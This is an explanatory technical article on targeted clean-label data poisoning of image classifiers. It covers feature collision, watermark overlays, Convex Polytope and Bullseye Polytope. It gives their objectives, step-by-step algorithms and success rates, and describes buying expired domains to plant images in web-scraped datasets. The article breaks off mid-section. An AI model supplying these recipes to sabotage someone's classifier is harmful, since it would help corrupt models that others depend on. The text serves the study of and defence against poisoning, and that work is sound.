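# Clean-label poisoning that makes an image classifier misidentify one chosen image

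## What the attack is and what the attacker controls

In clean-label data poisoning, an attacker slightly alters a few training examples but leaves their labels correct, so that a model trained on them makes one chosen mistake. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that learn from labelled pictures to sort new pictures into a fixed set of classes. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) used CIFAR-10, a standard research collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes such as dog, bird and airplane. They chose one photograph of a bird from the separate test pictures, which are not used for training. They then altered 500 dog pictures so faintly that a person still sees ordinary dogs, and kept the label "dog" on each. Most networks trained on the whole collection classified that bird as a dog. With ResNet20, a common network design, the attack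 worked in 72% of attempts across ten birds (each with its own set of altered dogs) and six training runs per bird. Accuracy on the other test pictures hardly changed.

The bird is the target image, the one picture the attacker wants misclassified, and nobody alters it. The original dog pictures are base images, their class is the base class, and the altered versions are poisons. The adversarial class is the wrong label the attacker wants for the target image. It is usually the same as the base class, so an attacker who wants the bird labeled "dog" alters pictures of dogs. The success rate is the share of trials in which the trained model gives the target image that label. Any other wrong label counts as a failure.

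Two numbers limit the attacker. The poison budget is the share of the training set that the attacker alters. On CIFAR-10 a budget of 1% means 500 pictures, which is a tenth of all the dogs, since the ten classes are equal in size. A percentage is a rough measure, though. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, found that success at a fixed percentage can still depend strongly on how large the dataset is. The perturbation bound, written ε, is the largest allowed change to any pixel value on the usual scale from 0 to 255. At ε = 8 each red, green or blue value may move up or down by at most 8, about 3% of the range. (Huang and colleagues also allowed a small shift of colours on top of that.)

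### How the victim trains

An image classifier has two parts, a feature extractor and a last layer. The extractor makes up nearly all of the network and turns a picture x into a list of numbers f(x), called its features. Inception v3, which several early experiments used, produces 2,048 features for each picture. These numbers are the picture's coordinates in feature space. The last layer has a list of weights w and an offset b for each class. It computes the score w·f(x) + b for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The boundary between any two classes is therefore flat in feature space, and any curved boundaries between the pictures themselves come from the extractor.

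The victim may train such a network in three ways:

- In linear transfer learning, the victim takes a feature extractor that someone has already trained on other data, freezes it, and trains only a new last layer.
- In end-to-end fine-tuning, the victim starts from a pre-trained network but goes on training all its layers on the new data.
- In training from scratch, all layers start from random weights.

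A frozen extractor greatly helps an attacker who has a copy of it, because the attacker can compute every picture's position in feature space in advance. In the other two regimes, the extractor changes as it trains on the poisons, so those positions may no longer be accurate. However, poisons are easier to insert into the data for training from scratch. Huang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning datasets tend to be small and well curated, while the large collections used to train from scratch often come straight from the web.

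### What the attacker knows and may touch

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks by what the attacker controls and knows. Clean-label poisoning of this kind requires control only over part of the training data. The attacker does not alter the training code or the test images, and does not assign labels. Attackers' knowledge varies more: a white-box attacker knows the model and how the victim trains it, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing and has to craft poisons on a surrogate model, hoping they also work on the real one. Many attackers fall between these extremes, and *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) splits partial knowledge and control into four questions: which features the attacker knows, which learning algorithm, which training examples, and which features the attacker can change.

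Many experiments make the generous assumption that the attacker has white-box knowledge. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do so in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* to measure the worst threat a defender could face, and they note that attacks through surrogates perform much worse. The assumption is most realistic in transfer learning, where the victim's extractor may well be a publicly available network.

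### The attack as a two-level optimisation

Training means adjusting a network's weights θ to make a loss small, the loss being a number that measures how badly the network's answers fit the given labels. The attacker also wants a small loss, but for a false statement: that the target image x_t belongs to the adversarial class y_adv. Write X_c for the clean training pictures, X_p for the poisons and Y for the labels, all of them correct. In the formulation that Huang and colleagues give, the attacker looks for

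$$\min_{X_p}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\big(x_t,\, y_{\text{adv}};\ \theta^*(X_p)\big), \qquad \text{where}\quad \theta^*(X_p) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(X_c \cup X_p,\, Y;\ \theta),$$

with every poison staying within ε of its base image. The right-hand problem belongs to the victim, who trains honestly on whatever data has arrived. The left-hand problem belongs to the attacker, who chooses the data knowing that the victim will do this.

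The poisons affect the attacker's loss only through θ*, the weights that training produces. To find out whether making one pixel slightly brighter helps, the attacker would have to retrain the network, and 500 CIFAR-10 images contain about 1.5 million pixel values. The usual shortcut is to compute a gradient, which shows which way to change every pixel value at once, but here that means working backwards through every step of training. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) puts the storage needed to do this naively at terabytes, even for MNIST, a small dataset of handwritten digits.

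A victim who trains from scratch starts from random weights and feeds in the data in random order. The attacker sees neither, and more computing power does not remove this difficulty. Huang and colleagues found that poisons tuned on a single network fit that network too closely and failed against a freshly initialised one, so even an exact solution for one training run might work poorly on the next.

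Storage has since become less of a problem. The algorithm of Engstrom and colleagues saves only some of the intermediate states of training and recomputes the rest when needed, which gives exact gradients through thousands of training steps for models with billions of parameters. But for ordinary training routines these gradients were often infinite or useless, and the researchers had to redesign training so that its outcome varied smoothly with the data. They then used the method to poison CIFAR-10 and cut overall accuracy from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack had only cut it to 91%. Lowering overall accuracy is a different goal from misclassifying one picture, and an attacker does not normally choose the victim's training routine. Xu and colleagues, writing in September 2026, still describe the existing targeted attacks as relaxations of the two-level problem, meaning that each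 replaces it with something easier to compute.

### Neighbouring attacks, and the trivial one

Several other attacks also make classifiers fail, and differ in what the attacker has to change.

| Attack | Training pictures | Labels | Test picture | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted clean-label poisoning | slight changes to a few | correct | unaltered | one chosen picture gets a chosen wrong label |
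| Adversarial example | unaltered | correct | slight change | the altered picture gets a wrong label |
| Backdoor | changes to some | false in some versions | attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch | any picture with the trigger gets a wrong label |
| Label flipping | unaltered | false for some | unaltered | one picture or many, depending on the labels |
| Accuracy-lowering poisoning | changes to some | false in some versions | unaltered | errors rise across the board |

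Adversarial examples and backdoors both require the attacker to change the input at test time, which is sometimes impossible. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, mention a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email, and a face recognition camera at a staffed security desk. The retailer cannot edit the competitor's messages, but might well be able to send mail that ends up in the filter's training data. Poisoning that lowers overall accuracy also needs no access at test time, but a victim who measures accuracy will notice it. Misclassifying one image out of 10,000 changes the measured accuracy too little to notice.

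An attacker who could also write labels could simply add the target image to the training set under the wrong label. Shafahi and colleagues explain that a network that overfits its training data would then assign that label when given the same image later. A clean-label attack instead assumes that a person, or some process outside the attacker's control, assigns the labels. A planted picture of a bird would be labelled "bird" and, if anything, would train the network to classify the target correctly. Suciu and colleagues warn that a picture altered until it resembles the target may also receive the target's true label, or be flagged by an outlier detector. The attacker is therefore limited to making small changes to the pixels of pictures that really do show dogs.

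People are bad at spotting such changes. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a test in which 48 professional annotators inspected poisoned images from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of those with altered content but unchanged labels. But some published clean-label attacks alter images conspicuously. When Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated two early attacks with their original, looser limits on alteration, one made a cat unrecognisable and the other covered an airplane in heavy noise.

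### The first attacks, 2017 and 2018

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, gave the first demonstration on an accurate neural network. Their tool, the influence function, comes from statistics and estimates how the loss on a test picture would change if one training picture changed slightly, without any retraining:

$$-\,\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla_x \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

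From right to left, the last factor measures how changing the pixels x of training picture z alters that picture's contribution to the training gradient. The inverse of H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, converts this into a shift of the trained weights. The first factor converts that shift into a change of loss on the test picture. Together, the factors give a local solution to the two-level problem. The calculation is manageable here because Koh and Liang froze Inception v3 and trained only its top layer, and the training loss for a single linear layer has a simple bowl shape.

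Koh and Liang used 900 dog and 900 fish pictures for training. The clean model classified 591 of 600 test pictures correctly, and for each of those 591 they tried to flip the answer by altering a single training picture in 100 small steps, retraining after each. They succeeded for 335, or 57%. Altering two training pictures flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. The altered pictures had to round to the same 8-bit pixel values as the originals. Taken literally, that would erase the alteration from any ordinary image file, so the experiment is better evidence of how sensitive the model was than of an attack someone could deliver. The setting also favoured the attack, with two very different classes and few training pictures, and Koh and Liang expected the attack to get harder as training sets grow. Importantly for later work, the alteration moved a picture in pixel space by less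 than 1% of the average distance between a training picture and the centre of its class, but in feature space by about the full average distance.

Suciu and colleagues followed in 2018 with StingRay, which they tested on CIFAR-10 and on malware and other security data. It picks base images that already lie near the target image in feature space and alters them to bring them closer still. In the image experiments, they updated all layers of a trained network with further batches of 32 images, of which 4, 16 or all 32 were poisons. Shafahi and colleagues objected that filling at least 12.5% of every batch with poisons may be unrealistic. An attacker who only leaves pictures on the web cannot control how the victim groups them into batches.

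### How poisons could get into a dataset

An insider could plant poisoned images, and so could a user of any service that trains on user uploads. The literature most often discusses web scraping, where the attacker posts images online and waits for a scraper to collect them.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines whether an outsider can reliably get chosen pictures into a training set, which was long an open question. Many large image collections are lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label, and every user downloads the pictures afresh. Some of the domains have since expired, and whoever buys one can serve any picture from the listed address. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned web pictures. For $1,000, the share rose to at least 0.05% and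 0.10% respectively, and to 0.61% for FaceScrub, an older and much smaller set of celebrity faces.

Those shares are far below the 1% budget of the usual CIFAR-10 experiment, but they still amount to many pictures: 0.01% of LAION-400M is about 40,000. Carlini and colleagues also simulated an attack on a model trained on pictures and their captions. Replacing 1,000 LAION-400M pictures, or 0.00025% of the collection, made the model misclassify one chosen image in 60% of trials. This is not evidence for clean-label poisoning as such, because although the attacker cannot edit the captions, nobody checks that the new pictures still match them, so the alterations need not be slight. The researchers looked for signs that anyone had used the expired-domain trick against LAION-400M or the smaller CC3M, and found none.

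Curators may filter out material that an attacker has planted on the web. In the newest measurement, which concerns text, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated planting comments on web pages that feed the training of language models (*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*). They detected comments on 3.4% of crawled pages. Text extraction preserved 72% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the quality filters, so an outsider could alter about 0.13% of all documents. Image collections have their own filters, so this figure does not apply to them. An attacker who takes over an expired domain avoids most such losses by swapping the images after the curators have finished. Checking each picture against a cryptographic hash of the original would expose the swap, but would also reject harmless changes such as resizing. Carlini and colleagues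 report that six of the ten datasets they examined have adopted such checks, while three newer ones were released without any.

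## Placing a poison next to the target in feature space

An attacker with a copy of the victim's frozen feature extractor can move a training image to a chosen place in feature space. The 2018 attack by Shafahi and colleagues moves it next to the target image. The attacker takes a base image, say of a dog, and alters it until the extractor gives it nearly the same features as the target image, say of a fish, while a person still sees a dog. Shafahi and colleagues call this a feature collision. Since the last layer receives only the features, it produces nearly the same output for both images. If training makes it classify the altered dog image as a dog, it will usually classify the fish image as a dog too.

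### The objective and its two steps

Write b for the base image, t for the target image and f for the feature extractor. The attacker looks for the poison

$$p = \arg\min_{x}\; \|f(x) - f(t)\|_2^2 \;+\; \beta\,\|x - b\|_2^2 .$$

The first term is the squared distance between the picture and the target in feature space, which is the sum of the squared differences over all the features. The second term is the squared distance between the picture and the base image in pixel values, and it keeps the picture looking like a dog. The number β sets the balance between the two terms. A larger β makes the poison look more like the base image but leaves it farther from the target in feature space.

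Neither term involves the victim's training, so the attack avoids the two-level problem: the attacker doesn't have to predict which weights training will produce. The attacker puts a poison next to the target in feature space and relies on the victim's normal training to make the classifier misidentify the target.

To find the poison, the algorithm starts from the base image and alternates two steps, with λ as the step size:

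$$\hat{x}_i = x_{i-1} - \lambda\,\nabla_x \|f(x_{i-1}) - f(t)\|^2, \qquad x_i = \frac{\hat{x}_i + \lambda\beta\, b}{1 + \lambda\beta}.$$

The first step changes every pixel value slightly to bring the picture's features closer to the target's. The second step pulls every pixel value part of the way back towards the base image. For example, if a pixel has the value 0.5 in the base image, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the first step raises it to 0.6, then with λβ = 0.25 the second step gives (0.6 + 0.25 × 0.5)/1.25 = 0.725/1.25 = 0.58, which undoes a fifth of the change.

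The second step undoes a fifth of the pixel's total change from the base image, so it removes more the further the pixel has moved. If the first step kept adding 0.1, the pixel would level off at 0.9, where the two steps cancel out. The penalty discourages large changes but does not rule them out. An attacker who wants a firm limit can drop the penalty and, after every gradient step, clip any pixel value that has moved more than ε from the base image back to that limit. Shafahi and colleagues tried both versions.

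In their main experiment, they repeated the steps up to 1,000 times for each poison, stopping early if the poison came within 3 units of the target in feature space. They chose 3 because it was the smallest distance between any two training pictures.

### Why small pixel changes are enough

Barely visible changes can give a dog the features of a fish, mainly because each feature depends on thousands of pixel values at once. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. If a feature is a weighted sum of these values and every weight is either +1 or −1, the attacker can raise each value with a positive weight by 8/255 and lower each value with a negative weight by the same amount. These changes all increase the feature, by a total of 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the feature by less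 than 2.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general argument that many small pixel changes can add up to a large change in a weighted sum. If an image has n pixel values, the weights have average size m, and no pixel value changes by more than ε, the sum can shift by up to εmn. The possible shift therefore grows with the number of pixel values, even when ε stays fixed.

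Real extractors are not linear, and a poison has to match all of the target's features at once, which is harder than shifting one. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that common network designs behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. The attacker also tends to have many more pixel values to adjust than features to match. The small CIFAR-10 network that Shafahi and colleagues attacked has 3,072 input pixel values and 192 features.

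Newer measurements also indicate that larger images help the attacker. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution pictures to several smaller sizes and measured how much distortion it took to fool classifiers at each size. Higher resolutions required less distortion, and forcing one particular wrong label took only a little more than causing any error. This study altered test pictures, but Shafahi and colleagues saw a similar effect with poisons, where higher-resolution base images needed fewer steps. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or the design of the networks.

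### How one poison turns the boundary

Before the victim retrains, the last layer would classify the poison as a fish, since its features lie on the fish side of the boundary. But the poison is labeled "dog", so training has to move the boundary until the poison is on the dog side. A toy example with two features shows how this also changes the target's classification. A positive score means "fish" and a negative score means "dog". The clean classifier uses the first feature as its score and ignores the second. After retraining on the poison, the score might be the first feature minus 1.5 times the second.

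| Picture | Features | Clean score | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical fish | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Typical dog | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Poison, labelled "dog" | (1, 0.9) | 1 | −0.35 |
| Target, a fish | (1, 1) | 1 | −0.5 |

The boundary has turned by 56 degrees. The typical fish and dog keep their labels, but the target is now classified as a dog. The retrained classifier relies partly on a feature in which the target differs from typical fish. An extractor with 2,048 features has many such directions, which helps explain how the boundary can turn so far without affecting many other pictures.

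Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) state in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* that the target is certain to receive the poison's label if the poison is closer to the target than to the new boundary. In the toy example, the poison is on the dog side, 0.19 from the boundary and only 0.1 from the target, so the target must also be on the dog side. Even if the poisons are close to the target, the attack can fail if the boundary is closer. Zhu and colleagues draw a case in which two poisons are the nearest training points to the target, but the boundary passes through the narrow gap between them and the target.

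Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on Koh and Liang's dog-versus-fish task, again with a frozen Inception v3. They ran 1,099 attacks, each with a different test picture as the target. For each attack, they added one poison to the 1,800 clean training pictures and retrained the last layer from random weights. The poison did not replace a training picture because its base image came from the test set.

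All 1,099 attacks succeeded, compared with 57% for Koh and Liang's method with one altered picture. The retrained classifiers gave the wrong answer with a median confidence of 99.6%. Accuracy on the test pictures fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%, and by at most 0.4 points. The success rate stayed at 100% when no pixel value could change by more than 2 out of 255, and also when the researchers added cats as a third class and attacked 100 randomly chosen targets.

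They also checked the explanation by comparing the last layer's weights with and without the poison. The poison had turned the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average, a large change for one picture among 1,801. Most of the turn happened during the first pass through the training data, so a victim who trains only briefly may still be vulnerable.

Shafahi and colleagues warn against expecting a 100% success rate elsewhere. Their last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training pictures to fit. As long as no two pictures are identical, a layer with more weights than examples can fit every label, including that of a dog surrounded by fish in feature space. The trained layer did overfit in all of their experiments, classifying every training picture correctly, including the poison. Adding cats as a third class still left more weights than pictures, because it added 2,048 weights and only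 900 pictures. The attack might be harder against a victim with far more pictures than weights, because the last layer could be forced to misclassify some training pictures, and a lone "dog" among hundreds of fish would likely be one of them.

The attacker in this experiment needed the extractor's weights but not the victim's training pictures. Researchers still use the collision in such settings. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, use it against image generators that learn from people's preferences between pairs of pictures, assuming that the developer relies on a frozen, openly available image encoder. *DRL-CLBA* (2026) adapts it to speech by making altered recordings collide with recordings that contain a backdoor trigger.

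### When all layers train

The attack gets much harder if the victim trains the whole network. Shafahi and colleagues studied this with a small version of AlexNet, a network design from 2012. They trained it on CIFAR-10, then added poisons to the same data and trained all the layers for ten more passes. The targets were airplanes and the base images were frogs, which is why the paper is called "Poison Frogs".

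A single poison failed. To see why, the researchers plotted the pictures' features before and after this extra training. Before it, the poison overlapped the target among the airplanes, so the collision had worked. Afterwards, the poison was back among the frogs and the target was still among the airplanes, while the last layer's boundary had hardly moved. The network had fitted the poison's label by changing its early layers, which detect simple patterns in the pixels. The attacker's changes to the poison had exploited flaws in those layers, and training on the poison with its correct label repaired the flaws.

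A victim who trains all layers on a poison is accidentally doing something much like adversarial training, a well-known defence. In adversarial training, the developer trains a network on altered pictures with correct labels so that it learns to resist the alterations. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this with handwritten digits, the error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The attacker therefore needs poisons that the network cannot easily separate from the target even after it has adjusted its features.

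Shafahi and colleagues made two changes. They used about 50 poisons, each from a different base image, and before altering each base image they laid a faint copy of the target over it:

$$b \;\leftarrow\; \gamma\, t + (1-\gamma)\, b .$$

The researchers call the overlay a watermark. With γ = 0.3, the new picture is 30% target and 70% frog. The usual optimisation then starts from this mixture. Every poison now contains some of the target's real shapes and colours, so training cannot remove the resemblance just by adjusting the network's early layers. Because the base images vary, the network has to find features that separate all 50 poisons from the target at once. The researchers argue that a network of moderate size fails to find such features, so when training moves the poisons towards the frogs, the target moves with them.

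With 50 poisons among 50,000 training pictures (0.1%), the attack made the network classify a bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. The rate was 53% for airplanes and frogs, and higher for airplanes that were already hard for the clean network to classify. The attack succeeded more often with more poisons and less often with a fainter overlay. The 60% and 53% rates, both for randomly chosen targets, each come from only 30 trials, so the 60% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

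When all layers train, the decision boundary turns by only a fraction of a degree, and the target is misclassified because it moves across the boundary in feature space. With a frozen extractor, the target stays where it is and the boundary turns far enough to put it on the wrong side. Someone checking for poisoning could therefore compare the last layer's weights before and after training to detect the large rotation a single poison causes with a frozen extractor, but the same comparison would show almost nothing when all layers train.

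To find out which parts of the method were necessary, Shafahi and colleagues removed one part at a time while attacking an airplane that the clean network recognised with about 70% confidence:

- With 50 poisons from a single base image, the attack failed. This comes closest to ordinary adversarial training, since the network sees many alterations of one picture and learns to ignore them.
- With varied base images and the overlay, but without the optimisation that brings the features together, it also failed.
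- Without the overlay, 50 optimised poisons from varied base images failed too.

So the attack's success does not depend on the overlay alone, even though the overlay is its most visible part. But this comparison follows only one target, so it cannot show how much each part contributes on average. The evidence for the overlay is better, because Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on 30 targets for each pair of classes and confirmed that feature collision fails without it.

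Their own method, which looks a few training steps ahead, succeeded in the same setting without an overlay. They plotted the features from one successful attack with five poisons and found that none of the poisons lay near the target or even among the pictures of its class. The target had still crossed the boundary after training, so moving it does not require a collision, although the attack of Shafahi and colleagues depends on one.

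The victim's situation in these experiments is also rather artificial. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that the network had already learned from clean copies of the same dataset that the attacker later poisoned. In effect, the attacker alters the data only for the last few passes of training, which is not what people normally mean by transfer learning. A victim who trains from scratch has no finished feature extractor in which the attacker can arrange a collision. Huang and colleagues tried feature-collision poisons in that setting, and none worked at any budget.

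### Whether the overlaid poisons still look clean

With a frozen extractor, the attack works within a perturbation bound of 2, which is hard to see. The overlay changes the image much more, because it moves each pixel value 30% of the way from the base image to the target, a change of up to 76 out of 255. To stay within the common bound of 8, the two images would have to differ by less than 27 at every pixel value, which is rare for photographs of a frog and an airplane. The optimisation then adds further changes, limited only by the penalty β.

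Shafahi and colleagues write that a 30% overlay is often hard to recognise in a small CIFAR-10 picture, and that an unsuspecting person would almost certainly still label the result "frog". At 50% the overlay becomes noticeable. They concede that the frogs made to attack airplanes do not always look clean, and say that the dogs made to attack birds look better. They think an inspector who does not know the target, and does not see all the poisons side by side, would probably not flag them. They also suggest hiding the target where it seems natural, for example by putting the airplane in the sky behind the frog. But they report no test with people, so these are only the impressions of researchers who knew what to look for.

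Schwarzschild and colleagues object that the original work set no limit on the changes to any pixel, "despite the attack being called 'clean-label'". Feature collision produced the unrecognisable cat in their re-creation. Their version with the overlay and the penalty succeeded in 92% of 100 trials, more often than the original, perhaps because they trained the victim for longer and at a higher learning rate. Success fell to 7% when they replaced the penalty with a bound of 8 on the change to each pixel.

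The disagreement is partly about what "clean" means. Someone asked only to name the animal will probably still label a frog with a faint airplane over it as a frog, so many of the overlaid poisons are clean-label by that standard. An inspector looking for signs of tampering might well notice the airplane. The 7% figure matters mainly for a victim who employs such inspectors. If nobody looks at the pictures after labelling, the attacker has little reason to stay within a bound of 8.

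The existing tests with people do not settle the question, because they used other attacks. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) ran the annotator test that Han and colleagues cite, in *META-SIFT*. Annotators missed over 86% of the altered pictures with correct labels. That is barely better than chance, because one picture in ten was a poison and flagging a tenth of them at random would have missed about 90%. But all the attacks of this type in the study were backdoors, and none used a 30% overlay of another picture. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) reports a labelling test for an attack that starts from computer-generated base images. Annotators sorted those base images into the ten CIFAR-10 classes with 96.8% accuracy, compared with 93% for ordinary photographs. The same test on the overlaid frogs would show whether people still label them correctly.

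Leaving out the overlay might not make the poisons look clean either. Zhu and colleagues, who include several of the Poison Frogs researchers, found that feature collision alone tends to make the target visible in the poison. When they altered pictures of hooks to attack a picture of a fish, a fish's tail appeared in one poison and almost a whole fish in another. They attribute this to the objective, which requires every poison to match the target in each of hundreds or thousands of features. The easiest way to match so many features is often to make the picture look like the target. Their test made the problem worse by requiring a match in several networks at once, but it also occurs with one. For the attack to succeed, the target only has to end up on the poisons' side of the boundary, which doesn't require each poison to copy all of the target's features.

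## Surrounding the target with several poisons

A poison image may be close to the target image in one network's feature space but far from it in another's. Two networks trained on the same images learn different features, even if they differ only in their random starting weights. An attacker who has to work with surrogate models can therefore produce a nearly perfect feature collision in the surrogates that fails in the victim's network.

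Zhu and colleagues first tried altering each poison until it collided with the target in many surrogate networks at once, hoping the victim's feature extractor would resemble theirs. The success rate against eight victim networks never rose above 50%. Their new attack, Convex Polytope (2019), places several poisons around the target, so no single poison has to reach it.

### Why a surrounded target takes the poisons' label

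Suppose the target is a frog and the attacker wants it labeled "ship". For any picture, let the ship lead be the last layer's ship score minus its frog score, so "ship" beats "frog" when the lead is positive. Because the last layer is linear, if a picture's features are an average of other pictures' features, its ship lead is the same average of their ship leads.

If training leaves three poisons, all labelled "ship", with leads of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, a target whose features are the average of theirs has a lead of 0.5. If the target's features are instead a weighted average, with no negative weights and weights that add up to 1, its lead is between 0.2 and 0.8. The set of all such weighted averages is called the convex hull of the poisons, which for three points is the triangle with those points as corners. The same reasoning applies to every other rival class, so a linear classifier that labels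 all the poisons "ship" must also label every point in their convex hull "ship".

Zhu and colleagues also prove the converse. If the target lies outside the hull, a flat boundary can separate it from all the poisons, so at least one linear classifier labels the poisons "ship" and the target something else. Whether training produces such a classifier depends on the other training pictures. If the target lies inside the hull, those pictures can keep it from being labeled "ship" only by making the classifier mislabel a poison.

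### Convex Polytope

The attacker has m surrogates with feature extractors f₁ to f_m and alters k base images b_j into poisons p_j. With t as the target, the attack solves

$$\min_{\{p_j\},\,\{c_{ij}\}}\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\|f_i(t) - \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_{ij}\, f_i(p_j)\big\|^2}{\|f_i(t)\|^2}, \qquad c_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_{ij}=1,$$

with every pixel value of p_j within ε of its value in b_j. The numerator is the squared distance, in surrogate i, between the target and a weighted average of the poisons. The denominator keeps a surrogate with large feature values from dominating the sum. Each surrogate has its own weights c, so the target may lie close to one poison in the first surrogate and halfway between two others in the second.

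The algorithm repeats three steps up to 4,000 times. First, it holds the poisons fixed and finds the best weights for each surrogate. Then it holds the weights fixed and moves the poisons one gradient step. Finally, it clips any pixel value that has moved by more than ε.

More surrogates make it more likely that the victim resembles one of them, but they all have to fit in memory. Zhu and colleagues added variety with dropout, which randomly switches off part of a network and scales up the rest to compensate. This makes each surrogate a slightly different network at every step, so poisons that depend on the quirks of one version do badly on the next. For one example target, dropout brought the poisons' hull much closer to the target in networks the attacker had not used.

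For the main experiment, the researchers trained surrogates and victims on the same 48,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. The 18 surrogates covered six network designs with three dropout settings each. Six of the eight victims shared a design with some of the surrogates but had different weights, and the other two had designs that the attacker had never used. Each victim then trained a new last layer on 500 more pictures, including five poisoned ships, for a poison budget of 1%. The researchers targeted 50 frog pictures, one at a time.

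Convex Polytope succeeded in about half or more of the attempts against most victims, which Zhu and colleagues summarise as a success rate of over 50% with 1% of the data poisoned. The conditions favoured the attack. The perturbation bound was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 25.5 out of 255, which is about three times the common bound of 8 and leaves visible noise. The victims also trained until they closely fitted all 500 pictures. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that every trial used the same pair of classes.

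### Bullseye Polytope

Convex Polytope doesn't move the target deeper once it is inside the hull, because the distance in the objective is already zero. Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) found in *Bullseye Polytope* that the target therefore tends to end up near the edge, with most of the weight on a few poisons. The weights start equal, but the first step of the algorithm soon shifts them towards the poisons closest to the target. With five poisons, the weights ended up about as uneven as if three had equal shares and the other two had none.

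The target will almost never lie exactly inside the hull in the victim's feature space. Five points span at most four dimensions, and an extractor usually produces hundreds of features, so nearly any mismatch between surrogate and victim pushes the target out. The attack can still succeed if the mismatch is too small to erase the target's lead.

With the same three poisons, whose leads are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, a target in the centre has equal weights and a lead of 0.5. A target near the edge, with weights of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, has a lead of only 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.23. If the mismatch lowers the target's lead by 0.3, the central target still has a lead of 0.2 and is classified as a ship, while the one near the edge drops to −0.07 and is still classified as a frog. The attacker would do better if the large weight fell on the poison with a lead of 0.8, but can't tell in advance which poisons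 the victim will classify most firmly. With equal weights, the attacker doesn't need to know.

Bullseye Polytope therefore fixes every weight at 1/k and minimises the distance between the target and the plain average of the poisons,

$$\Big\|f_i(t) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} f_i(p_j)\Big\|^2,$$

scaled and summed over the surrogates as before. This may look like a return to feature collision, and Zhu and colleagues did describe collision as the equal-weight case of their objective. Aghakhani and colleagues correct them. Collision penalises each poison separately for its distance from the target, while Bullseye penalises only the distance of their average. With a single feature, a target at 1 and poisons at 0 and 2, the Bullseye distance is zero. The collision objective is 1 + 1 = 2, and minimising it would drag both poisons onto the target.

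The researchers tested whether equal weights help only because they are fixed, which simplifies the optimisation. They ran the attack with nine other sets of fixed weights, from very uneven to nearly equal. The more even sets generally did better, especially against unfamiliar network designs, so centring the target seems to matter. They also argue for centring on theoretical grounds. The result of training does not depend on the order in which the poisons are listed, and any function with this property can be written in terms of an average of some features of the poisons. They concede that these need not be the features that the surrogates compute, so the experiment is the better evidence.

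Because the weights are fixed, the optimiser can no longer adjust them to follow the random changes that dropout makes, so the objective varies more from step to step. To reduce this variation, the researchers compute each poison's features three times, with different parts of the network switched off each time, and use the average. Both of the gains that the researchers emphasise come from this version. In linear transfer learning, its success rate was 7.44 percentage points higher than Convex Polytope's, averaged over the eight victims and the whole course of the optimisation. In end-to-end fine-tuning, the gain was 26.75 points, compared with 18.25 for Bullseye without the repeated computations.

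Bullseye's gain in speed over Convex Polytope is larger. Making five poisons with Convex Polytope took about 17 GPU-hours, about 15 of them spent finding the weights. The version of Bullseye with three draws was 11 times faster in linear transfer learning and 12 times faster in end-to-end fine-tuning. With ten poisons and 800 steps, plain Bullseye took 7 minutes and Convex Polytope took 603 minutes. Xu and colleagues left Convex Polytope out of their 2026 study because they had to run thousands of attacks, and each would have taken over an hour, compared with 100 seconds for Bullseye.

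Bullseye can also work with less visible noise than its default bound of 25.5 allows. When Aghakhani and colleagues stopped the attack after 800 steps, it succeeded in 42.5% of attempts at that bound and 33% at a bound of just under 8. They also tested the version with three draws on all 90 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with five targets each. It averaged 41%, compared with 47% for frogs and ships, so results from that commonly used pair slightly overstate the attack's average success. Another variant targets several photos of the same object.

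Surrounding the target helps even when the attacker has the victim's exact extractor. In that setting, Han and colleagues (2026) used 500 poisons per attack and succeeded in 95% to 100% of 20 trials with Bullseye, but in 15% to 35% with feature collision. Since the extractors match, the likely reason for the gap is the perturbation bound, which was between 8 and 22. Under a tight bound, one poison may be unable to reach the target in feature space, but the average of many can still match it.

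### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee assumes that the victim's classifier gives every poison the label "ship". Often it does not. Aghakhani and colleagues measured this in linear transfer learning, again after 800 steps:

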